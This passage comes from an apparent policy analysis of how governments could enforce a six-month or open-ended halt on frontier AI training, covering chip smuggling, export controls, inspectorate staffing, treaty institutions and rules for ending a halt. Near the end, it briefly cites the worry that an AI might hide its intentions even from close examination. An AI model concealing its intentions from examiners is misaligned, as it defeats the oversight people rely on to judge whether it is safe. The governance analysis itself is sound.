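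How much trust this takes depends on what each government wants. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values a world it leads at 1, a shared world at 0.8, a world its rival leads at 0.4 and extinction at 0. If it expects to win any race, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if the rival also holds back, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the rival rushes. The government should hold back if it is at least 61% sure that the rival will too. If it values a shared world at only 0.6, it has to be 89% sure. If it values a shared world below about 0.56, it rushes even when it is certain that the rival will comply, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

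Enforcement is easier in a stag hunt, where inspections only have to reassure each side that the other is complying, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where governments also need penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

The example no longer holds if one government does not believe in the danger. Suppose its leaders put the risk at 5% if they rush and 1% if nobody does. If they value a shared world at 0.8, rushing is worth 0.95 and holding back 0.79, so they rush whatever the rival does. Carlsmith acknowledges such a government might not even want an agreement, which makes the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma. He suggests it might still join for another reason, such as keeping a rival from using AI to gain military supremacy.

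The 10% figure also holds only if going slower makes AI much safer, and a six-month pause probably would not cut the risk from 50% to 10%. Each side gains less from cooperating on a short pause, but it also gives up less.

### Tax havens and AI havens

Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett, who studied the computing behind AI innovations) is much more pessimistic. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he compares a long halt to the fight against tax havens. Governments would collect more if they all taxed capital at a high rate, but any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the rest, and tax havens have survived repeated attempts to abolish them. He argues that a country that developed advanced AI while others held back could gain far more than a tax haven does, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. If he is right about the size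 of the gain, sanctions could hardly match it.

The comparison is more convincing about why a country would become an AI haven than about how it could. A tax haven needs little more than a law and some banks, but an AI haven needs chips, and governments can stop chip shipments more easily than money transfers. Matthew Barnett expects this obstacle to fade because the price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945. He argues that even if a ban raised hardware prices by 1,000%, further progress could bring them back down within about a decade. But that assumes someone outside the ban keeps making better chips, which is unlikely if the countries that make them have joined it.

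Havens can cause trouble without training a dangerous model. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects members to bear the cost of monitoring outsiders and to worry that other members are doing secret research in havens. Researchers might move to a haven, where a few experts could make a large difference. Companies in a haven could also sell AI services more cheaply without compliance costs, and companies in member countries would lobby their governments to leave.

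### Evidence from chip smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have made a large business of getting around the rules. CNAS (2023), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, guessed that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand chips would reach China illegally in 2023. The estimates for later years are far higher:

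| Source | Period | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first row comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), and the other three come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. One starts with the cases publicly alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered shipments to reach about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells, which gives about 700,000.

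These estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, and the publication ChinaTalk started its estimate from the CNAS figure. Customs records give a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's. A single owner of all these chips could complete four training runs of 10^27 FLOP in six months. The same chips could instead fill about 41,000 clusters of 16.

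Prosecutors have brought much larger cases in 2026. In March, they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. A contractor pleaded guilty in October to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the founder denies the charges. Prosecutors also say the contractor deceived a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that had already left for China. An inspection protects against diversion only if the officer can confirm which chips are there.

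On 1 October, the FBI and other agencies announced the arrest of a California company owner over more than $300 million of servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026). *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts eleven people charged and two guilty pleas in four cases filed since November 2025. Such totals depend on whether they count what smugglers ordered or what arrived. For example, the Super Micro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, according to Epoch AI.

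Smuggled chips sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so someone who buys $100 million of servers can earn $50 million to $100 million before expenses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of diverted chips, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If a smuggler's chance of paying a penalty were also a quarter, the penalty would have to exceed four times the profit, or $200 million to $400 million, to deter the deal. CNAS thinks several known cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, which is barely enough even if courts impose them every time. The profits from three reported cases were more than double the US government's annual budget for enforcing export controls.

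Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centers. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US rules generally allowed this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the US government sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries.

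The threshold for "significant" computing is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilization, a customer with that many would need more than a century to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, but only 39 days to reach 10^24. A halt with the lower limit would need much tighter controls on renting than the new rule provides. Data centers would have to find out who owns even their small customers, and chips in the United States would need the same attention. A CBS News investigation found that some US companies with Chinese owners had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

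### How a halt would differ from export controls

Under export controls, factories still sell millions of chips to lawful buyers, and a smuggler only has to divert a few of them. China does not ban the sale of smuggled chips, so buyers there can run them openly. If the United States and China both joined a halt, the Chinese police would also be looking for hidden chips, and buyers would have to hide the building, the electricity and the finished model as well as the purchase. A black market on the scale of 2025 would be much harder to sustain.

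Other differences would make smuggling worse. If governments cut chip production, black-market prices could rise far above twice the normal level. Most cases so far involve middlemen working for profit, whereas a government running a secret project can protect its suppliers from arrest. Export controls that keep 97% of the world's chips from a rival may satisfy a government that only wants to slow that rival down, but the remaining 3% could be enough to break a halt.

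How much smuggling a halt can tolerate depends mostly on its compute limit. A one-year run of 10^27 FLOP needs 79,000 H100s, equal to more than a quarter of all the chips smuggled into China in 2025. A six-month run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 159. According to Epoch AI, one seller told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If those were H100s, one such order would be enough to exceed the 10^24 limit even in a six-month halt.

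| | Six-month case | Open-ended case |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest ways to cheat or stall | Starting a run just before the deadline; disputing inspectors' access | Secret state projects; smuggling; moving work to nonmembers |
| What a violator gains | A few months' lead | A lead for as long as others comply |
| Chance of getting caught, at 20% a year | 11% | 67% in five years, 99% in 20 |
| Role of the black market | Small, since companies can still buy chips legally | Large, since any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored facility |

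Stockpiling chips for use after the pause is the main problem in the six-month case, and it is legal. Governments could ban it, but they would then have to monitor chip purchases as well as training runs.

### What governments could do, and what it would intrude on

Governments can make cheating less attractive by making chips harder to get, raising the chance of discovery, rewarding members or punishing violators. These measures affect different people:

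| Measure | Added intrusion | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Records of who owns each chip, and perhaps where it is | Chips already sold |
| Buying back undeclared chips | Very little, since owners come forward themselves | Owners who want computing more than money |
| Rewards for informants | Colleagues have a reason to watch each other | Projects that a government protects |
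| Shared benefits | Supervision of work on shared chips | Countries that expect to gain more alone |
| Sanctions | Checks on trade, payments and travel | Governments willing to bear the cost |

CNAS suggests tracking new chips by having sellers notify the US government whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owners. It also wants chip designers to add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, proposes certifying distributors and using only approved shipping companies. These steps mostly affect businesses that already handle customs forms, but features inside the chips could intrude on everyone who owns one. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act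 in the US Congress excludes consumer devices and leaves performance limits and remote monitoring for later study. The paper warns that badly designed rules could make customers lose trust in American chipmakers. A six-month pause could do without features inside the chips, but an open-ended halt would probably need some of them.

Buy-backs would suit the small owners who are hardest to find. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying a million undeclared H100-equivalents would cost $31 billion, or $62 billion at twice that price. Anyone who wanted the chips for a secret project would have to outbid the government. But a generous price would also encourage people to buy new chips just to sell them back, so governments would need to control production first. A government running its own secret project would have no reason to sell its chips at any price.

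CNAS would model rewards for informants on a US securities program that pays them 10% to 30% of the penalty, or $20 million to $60 million in a $200 million case. It would also let private citizens sue violators and keep part of the proceeds. If these incentives doubled each person's chance of reporting to 1% in the example with 50 insiders, the yearly chance of discovery would rise from 22% to 39%. Large rewards also attract false reports, and the people accused would have to open their offices and records to investigators. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would offer asylum as well, because money is little use to someone whose own government runs the secret project.

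For countries, the most natural reward is access to AI itself. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving members time on the coalition's chips for beneficial work and having wealthy members pay much of poorer members' monitoring costs. Members would have a reason to stay, since leaving would end their access to the chips. But somebody would have to check that the shared chips were used only for permitted work. Countries outside the coalition would face bans on their AI services, trade restrictions and a cutoff of chips and chipmaking equipment. Under the team's proposal, researchers who moved abroad to do banned work would also risk arrest.

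### Managing without every country

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt can work without every country joining if its members control chips, factories and cloud computing. The United States, China and their close allies could together cut off any outsider's supply of advanced chips and stop it from renting computing in their data centers. If the coalition held together, an outsider would be limited to the chips it already had.

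A rough calculation supports this for new chips. If an outsider could buy chips at the recent worldwide rate, its computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year. With methods also improving threefold a year, its capacity to train AI would grow almost eightfold a year. Under an embargo, it would lose perhaps 9% of its chips each year, and its training capacity would grow only about 2.7-fold. That would slow the outsider considerably but not stop it. The team concedes that better methods could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, though it thinks this would take many years.

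An outsider that already has many chips is a more urgent problem. A country with 1% of the world's AI computing, or about 380,000 H100-equivalents, could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 11 weeks. The coalition therefore has to include every country with a large stock of chips, even for a six-month pause. A few hundred chips are enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so almost any country outside the agreement could become a haven for runs of that size.

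If trade restrictions fail, the MIRI Technical Governance Team would let members use cyberattacks and then seize or disable the hardware. Carlsmith thinks the threat of such attacks may be necessary even between members, in case one expels the inspectors. He suggests building approved data centers where other members could strike them, but warns that relying more on force raises the risk of war, including war between major powers. A six-month pause among the few countries with the largest sites could end before anyone had to consider attacking a data center, but in a halt lasting decades, members would have to keep that threat believable through every change of government.

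## Staffing a permanent monitoring body

Governments are less likely to consider force if they believe the inspectors' reports. For a six-month pause, existing agencies and firms can lend the inspectors. An open-ended halt needs a permanent body to employ them, with its own budget, laboratories, legal powers and way of settling disputes.

### Borrowed staff for six months

Governments have set up inspections quickly before. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq in April 1991 to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and the first inspectors arrived in May. They came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a special UN commission, which relied heavily on experts lent by governments.

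A six-month pause could work the same way. The United States and China could borrow staff from nuclear regulators, export control offices and audit firms and send them to inspect each other's largest sites. Each government would order its own companies to let the inspectors in, and officials from the two governments could settle disputes directly.

Borrowed staff are poorly suited to monitoring a longer halt, because their employers want them back and their careers still depend on the government that sent them. In Iraq, American intelligence used the UN commission's inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. News of this in 1999 helped discredit the commission, and the UN replaced it with one that employed its own inspectors.

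A permanent body takes much longer to build. Countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces it, did not start work until 1997. An open-ended AI halt would therefore probably start with borrowed inspectors too. In the meantime, every member would have to pass laws giving the new body's staff a right of entry and protecting them from arrest for doing their jobs.

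### How many inspectors it takes

A week has 168 hours, and one person works about 40 of them, less after holidays, illness and training. Keeping one post filled around the clock therefore takes about five people. If two inspectors are always on duty, each site needs ten.

Visits take far fewer people. About 280 IAEA inspectors spent 14,600 days in the field in 2021, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards* (2022), or about 52 days each. The table uses that rate for one-day visits by two inspectors. For remote monitoring, it assumes that one analyst on duty can watch 100 sites and that two inspectors visit each site once a year.

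| Sites | Two inspectors always present | Monthly visits | Remote monitoring and a yearly visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 people | 23 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 460 | 90 |
| 30,000 | 300,000 | 14,000 | 2,700 |
| 200,000 | 2 million | 92,000 | 18,000 |

These figures are illustrations, and nobody knows whether one analyst could watch 100 data centers. The figures also leave out managers, lawyers, technicians and laboratory staff. The IAEA's safeguards department, which does its inspections, employs about 870 people, roughly three for every inspector.

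Monthly visits are enough for a site with 160,000 H100s if the limit is 10^27 FLOP. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same site could finish a banned run in just over four hours, and a site with 1,000 H100s could do it in 29 days. Only the smallest clusters would be slow enough for yearly visits. A lower limit therefore requires inspectors to cover more small sites and to stay at the large ones almost constantly.

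A body enforcing the lower limit would probably mix the methods. If it kept two inspectors at each of the 1,000 largest sites, monitored the next 29,000 remotely and visited another 170,000 once a year, it would need about 19,000 inspectors and analysts. That is nearly 70 times the number of inspectors at the IAEA and nearly four times MIRI's estimate of the technical staff at the top AI companies, though counting chips and checking seals does not require knowing how to train a model.

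*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or about €200,000 for each person in the safeguards department. At that rate, 500 people would cost €100 million a year, 19,000 people €3.8 billion, and 300,000 people €60 billion.

Governments could also reduce the number of sites. Scher and colleagues would give members 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, and the monitoring body could order them to merge facilities if there were still too many to watch. Inspectors would have to be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If members merged 200,000 clusters into 1,000 sites, 10,000 resident inspectors could cover them. But a university would have to keep its servers in someone else's building, and it could move them only with approval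 and 14 days' notice.

### What existing inspectorates manage

Three international organizations already do comparable work. The figures for the OPCW and the nuclear test ban network are approximate.

| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW | Nuclear test ban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it monitors | More than 1,300 nuclear sites | Nearly 5,000 industrial sites, with about 240 inspections in a normal year | Signs of nuclear explosions, from 337 planned stations and laboratories, over 300 of them working |
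| Inspectors | About 280 | Perhaps 100 to 150 | No permanent inspectorate |
| Yearly budget | €171 million | €80 million or somewhat more | About $130 million |
| Access | Declared sites, and other places where a country has accepted wider rules | Declared sites, and any site if a member demands a challenge inspection | Data from the stations; inspections only if the treaty takes effect |

The IAEA comes closest to the monitoring body a halt would need, and its work shows how far equipment can replace people. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and similar checks in 191 countries, or only two or three visits per site. It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). An inspector can close a container of uranium with a coin-sized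 seal and come back years later to check whether anyone has opened it. Seals work much less well on a data center that keeps running, because chips can do banned work without anyone moving them.

The other two organizations show that rights of access can go unused or never take effect. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none has done so since the convention took effect in 1997. The test ban organization's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, but the organization cannot send inspectors because the 1996 treaty has never taken effect. The United States and China are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it.

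All three also depend on governments to pay. The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's budget and have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The regular budget pays for inspections, but the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that new equipment and methods depend heavily on voluntary contributions. Donors can therefore influence which capabilities the agency develops.

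War can also stop inspections. The IAEA suspended all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the fighting, and by early June it had returned only to the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). It had still not inspected the facilities damaged in the June 2025 war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). If inspectors lost access for a year during an AI halt, 80,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in that time.

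### How nuclear safeguards grew

The IAEA opened in 1957. Its early safeguards rules, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), had the narrow aim of keeping countries from using the agency's assistance, or projects it supervised, for military purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. In practice, inspectors mostly checked that the material a government had declared was still there.

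Iraq was a member, and its declared material was in order. Inspectors visited its main nuclear center, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. After the 1991 war, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that their routine visits did not cover.

The agency began wiping surfaces at nuclear sites with small cotton cloths to collect dust, a method that can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which countries also declare uranium mines, related research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice. When they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see any building there with as little as two hours' notice.

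Countries can refuse the protocol. By June 2025, 191 countries had safeguards agreements in force, but 47 of them had not yet brought the protocol into force, according to IAEA figures. Countries with very little nuclear material could also sign an agreement that suspended most inspections. The IAEA's board changed the standard text of that agreement in 2005, but 13 countries still used the old version 20 years later. The IAEA says it can no longer conclude whether such countries are complying.

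An AI monitoring body that at first monitored only declared sites would probably follow the same path. It would report for years that everything was in order, then miss a secret project and ask for much wider powers. A six-month pause would end before this could happen. In an open-ended halt, governments should expect inspections to become more intrusive after the first serious failure, even if the treaty starts modestly.

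Inspectors might also get those powers too late. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq, and many countries took much longer to accept it. If the computing needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will fall about 700-fold in six years. Iraq never completed a bomb, so the world had time to correct the rules, but a single successful secret training run might cause a disaster. This is a strong reason to include a right to inspect undeclared sites from the start, although governments may refuse to sign a treaty that contains one.

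### The institutions in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues would give control to an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its two initial members. The council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the work, with divisions for tracking chips, checking how people use them, controlling research, combining information, technical reviews, administration and legal questions. The council would appoint the technical body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them.

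The draft leaves much of the inspecting to the American and Chinese governments. Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start, on-site inspectors from both countries would have to check that the program uses only methods on an approved list and approve the run in writing. This should reassure two rivals that do not trust a neutral agency, but it also lets each of them block the other's legal projects, or those of a third country, for reasons unrelated to safety.

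Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages, because they see no political will for it yet. The first steps would build confidence and make each side's AI work more visible to the other, and stricter controls would follow. Borrowed inspectors could probably handle the early stages while the permanent body recruited and trained its own. A staged start would be safer for the institution, but companies could keep training larger models until the later stages took effect.

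### Who controls the inspectors

The council could make new decisions only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body. The director-general could lower a compute limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Requiring approval protects members from an overreaching director, but it also lets either government keep the limits where they are as training requires less compute, which is a serious weakness in a long halt.

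If approving a challenge inspection also takes consensus, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI treaty could copy that rule, but only with a much larger council.

Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly, and they would let it add members. Countries outside the council would have to admit inspectors without a vote. The IAEA's 35-member board is slower, but its decisions may be easier for the rest of the world to accept.

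Only council members would pay for the regular budget, so the United States and China, which together pay 45% of the IAEA's, would at first cover all of it. If one of them paid late, the body could lose about half its income. Governments have also put pressure on the heads of such agencies. In 2002, members of the OPCW voted, at Washington's urging, to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, and an international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, the Bush administration wiretapped the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, because it thought he was too lenient toward Iran. A consensus rule would make it harder for one country to remove a director, but it would not prevent wiretapping.

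### Protecting what inspectors learn

A permanent body would collect the locations of the world's AI chips, the training programs of leading AI companies and the names of many researchers. An intelligence agency could break into this one archive more easily than into fifty companies.

Under MIRI's draft, developers must submit all the code and data for every monitored run. Inspectors can study them only under supervision, the system logs each access, and nobody may take data or storage devices out of the building. These rules limit what an inspector could steal, but they don't stop an experienced inspector from remembering what they saw. The technical body would also pass information about declared runs to the US and Chinese governments, so companies in other countries would have to trust both.

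To reveal less, Daley suggests a technical secretariat, run jointly by both countries, that would receive only narrowly defined records of chip use and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. It would ask for access to a site only if something looked wrong, and the parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach. Harack and colleagues propose a data center, verified by both sides, where software could check sensitive information without showing it to either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that checks built into hardware would also need fewer human auditors and could help where rivals cannot agree on a third party. Most of this would not be ready in time for the first inspectors.

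Removing names from samples before sending them to laboratories can also protect secrets. The IAEA does this with the dust samples its inspectors collect, and outside laboratories analyze about 80% of them. An AI monitoring body could likewise send unnamed chips and network equipment to outside laboratories to be opened and checked for tampering, provided the parts held no stored data.

### The body after ten years

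Ten years into a halt, thousands of people would have jobs and pensions that depend on it. They would also be the main experts on whether it was still needed. Even if they were honest, their judgment could be biased, because people who spend their days looking for violations tend to see danger. A monitoring body should not be the only judge of when a halt can end.

Organizations also find new work. The OPCW had overseen the destruction of most declared chemical weapons by 2018, when its members gave it the power to identify who had used such weapons in Syria. The IAEA now keeps staff at a nuclear plant on the front line in Ukraine. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) reports that the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, set out to make it more than a safeguards agency and is running for UN secretary-general. Many governments welcomed these changes,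 but an AI monitoring body would have more tempting ways to expand. It would already have records of chip use and researchers' jobs, and members might ask it to look for cybercrime, copyright violations or political opponents.

The body could also become too weak. The IAEA's 2026 budget is the same in euros as in 2025, so inflation reduces what it can do while the amount of nuclear material it monitors keeps growing. An AI monitoring body with a frozen budget would fall behind much faster if repeated reductions in the limits kept adding sites to inspect. Its members could then truthfully say that inspections were continuing, even though inspectors reached fewer of the sites that mattered.

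Limiting staff to short terms would keep them from depending too much on the halt. The OPCW has generally limited its employees to seven years of service for a similar reason, although it loses experienced people as a result. Turnover could do more harm among AI inspectors, because a former inspector would need a new job and would know how several rival companies train their models.

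## Renewing or ending the halt

A halt can end well before its treaty's deadline if the parties fall out, or well after it if they find that the danger remains. Enforcers have to prepare for both. Inspectors on loan need permission to stay longer, and the laws that let them into data centers should not expire before governments can vote on an extension. The treaty also has to settle who keeps the chip records and trade secrets if the halt collapses.

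### How four earlier moratoria ended

| Moratorium | Planned length | Actual length | Verification | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing, 1958–61 | One year | Two years and ten months | Monitoring from outside, no inspections | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Until scientists could hold a conference | About seven months | None beyond scientists watching each other | Guidelines replaced it |
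| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Until a review produced a new policy | Three years and two months | Control over federal grants | Officials began reviewing projects one by one |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors, 2011 | Three months | Permanent | Regulators, at plants nobody could hide | Parliament made the closures permanent |

The suspension of nuclear testing is the closest comparison to an AI halt, because it involved rival governments that did not trust each other. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He would then renew the suspension one year at a time if an agreed inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress.

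The Soviet Union kept testing after the suspension began on 31 October. This freed the United States from its offer to suspend tests, but it held back anyway, according to Eisenhower (1958) in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. The Soviet tests soon stopped too. In 1959, the United States extended its suspension by two months to give negotiators more time, TIME reported. The suspension formally expired that December without an inspection system, but neither side resumed testing for another 20 months. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) promised only to give notice before testing again and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

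On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Soviet testing began two days later, with more than 40 tests in about two months. In a speech published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had been preparing in secret for many months. He vowed never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium". American officials told reporters that ruling out secret preparations would require more extensive verification than detecting tests would, according to the New Zealand newspaper *Press* (1962).

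A government planning to leave an AI halt could prepare in the same way, by collecting data, testing methods on small models and assigning staff. Inspectors who look only for large training runs would see none of this. Kennedy also said the United States could not keep good scientists and large laboratories on standby for years in case the other side broke the agreement. This problem would be smaller in a six-month AI pause, since companies would keep their staff and chips busy with other work. After a ten-year halt, members that had obeyed the rules might need much longer to restart than one that had been preparing to cheat.

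The other three cases involved no rival governments. Biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause lasted until the Asilomar conference. The US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that could make certain viruses deadlier or more contagious. After the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest reactors for three months. That summer its parliament closed eight reactors for good and ordered the other nine to close by 2022, although the last three ran until April 2023.

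Four well-known cases cannot show how likely an AI halt is to last. Only two began with a fixed length. Both outlasted it, but one then collapsed and the other became permanent. Verification does not explain the difference, because Germany extended its moratorium for political reasons.

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, divides moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lift and those that become lasting bans. He puts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium in the second group because of the 1963 treaty, but testing had resumed almost two years before that treaty. In 2023, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of AI restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. That range is a personal judgment, and a few historical cases cannot narrow it much.

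### What builds up while training stops

If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during a halt, they can train much more powerful models as soon as it ends. This unused ability is called compute overhang. At recent rates of chip buying and method improvement, it grows 7.8-fold a year. The table compares this with a halt that stops chip production and slows research to a quarter of its usual pace, while 9% of existing chips fail each year.

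| Length of halt | Chips and research unrestricted | No new chips, research at a quarter of its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.8 times | 1.1 times |
| One year | 7.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Two years | 61 times | 1.4 times |
| Five years | 29,000 times | 2.5 times |

The middle column probably overstates the growth during a long halt, because companies that could not train large models would buy fewer chips and could not fully test some new methods. Even so, a restart after several years could compress years of progress into a few months. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to learn from the weaker models in between.

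Matthew Barnett argues that governments would expect this jump and might extend the halt to avoid it. The longer they waited, the larger the jump would become and the harder it would be to lift the halt. They could instead raise the compute limit gradually, but inspectors would have to keep enforcing it until it caught up with what the chips could do. If chip production had continued through a five-year halt and governments then tripled the limit every six months, catching up would take almost four years.

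Defenders of a strict halt can reply that the overhang comes mostly from what the halt doesn't restrict. In the table, five years with no new chips and little research add slightly less overhang than six months without those restrictions. This is a good argument for limiting chip production in any halt that might last, though restricting research as well is far more intrusive. MIRI's draft restricts research but lets factories keep selling chips under monitoring. If chip sales grew at the recent rate, the ability to train would still increase several hundredfold in five years.

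Governments could also extend a halt out of habit. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait. Each generation of leaders might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades for safer AI. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but thinks the danger is greater when one international body controls the timing. Such a body would also have an interest in its own survival.

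Peter Barnett warns that future developments could make AI harder to restrain, so governments that let a halt lapse might not be able to impose another.

### Rules for ending a halt

| Exit rule | What ends the halt | What enforcers need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | A date | Nothing beyond what they already check |
| Renewal by vote | Too few votes to continue | A regular report on whether members are complying |
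| Safety evidence | Proof that certain conditions hold | Safety research, and probably the models it studies |
| Stage-by-stage approval | Nothing ends it all at once; each larger step needs permission | The methods and test results behind every new step |

Automatic expiry is the least intrusive rule, but it lets everyone restart on the same day whether or not the danger has passed. A vote lets governments respond to new evidence. Eisenhower's offer was an early version, in which each renewal depended on working inspections. The same condition in an AI halt would give members a reason to admit inspectors, but a member that wanted to leave could block inspections and then cite their failure. If renewal needs the consent of both the United States and China, either can end the halt. If both must agree to end it, either can prolong it, although the other could still withdraw.

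Scher and colleagues would base the decision to renew or end the halt on safety evidence. Before the halt ends, they suggest requiring a proven record in alignment research, a consensus about its methods, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each added condition could prolong the halt, and some, such as preventing concentrated power, may never be fully met.

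Matthew Barnett doubts that companies could prove a new system safe within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from close examination. Carlsmith objects to demanding formal proof or near-total agreement because delay also does harm. He would weigh the safety gained from another year of delay against that harm.

Under his own approach, developers would need permission for each larger step, and the rules would continue to apply afterwards. Within one country, this could work much like the approval of aircraft or medicines. A company would submit its evidence to a regulator that builds no AI and keeps the company's secrets from its competitors. Regulators could relax the standard if an illegal project were catching up, because a cautious developer that waited too long might lose its lead to a reckless one.

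A neutral regulator is much harder to find between rival countries. International reviewers might need to know how an American company plans to train its next model to judge whether the model is safe. The US government would probably assume that anything Chinese reviewers read would reach the Chinese government, and China would assume the same about American reviewers. A leaked method that cut the computing needed by two-thirds would save a secret project about a year at the usual rate of progress.

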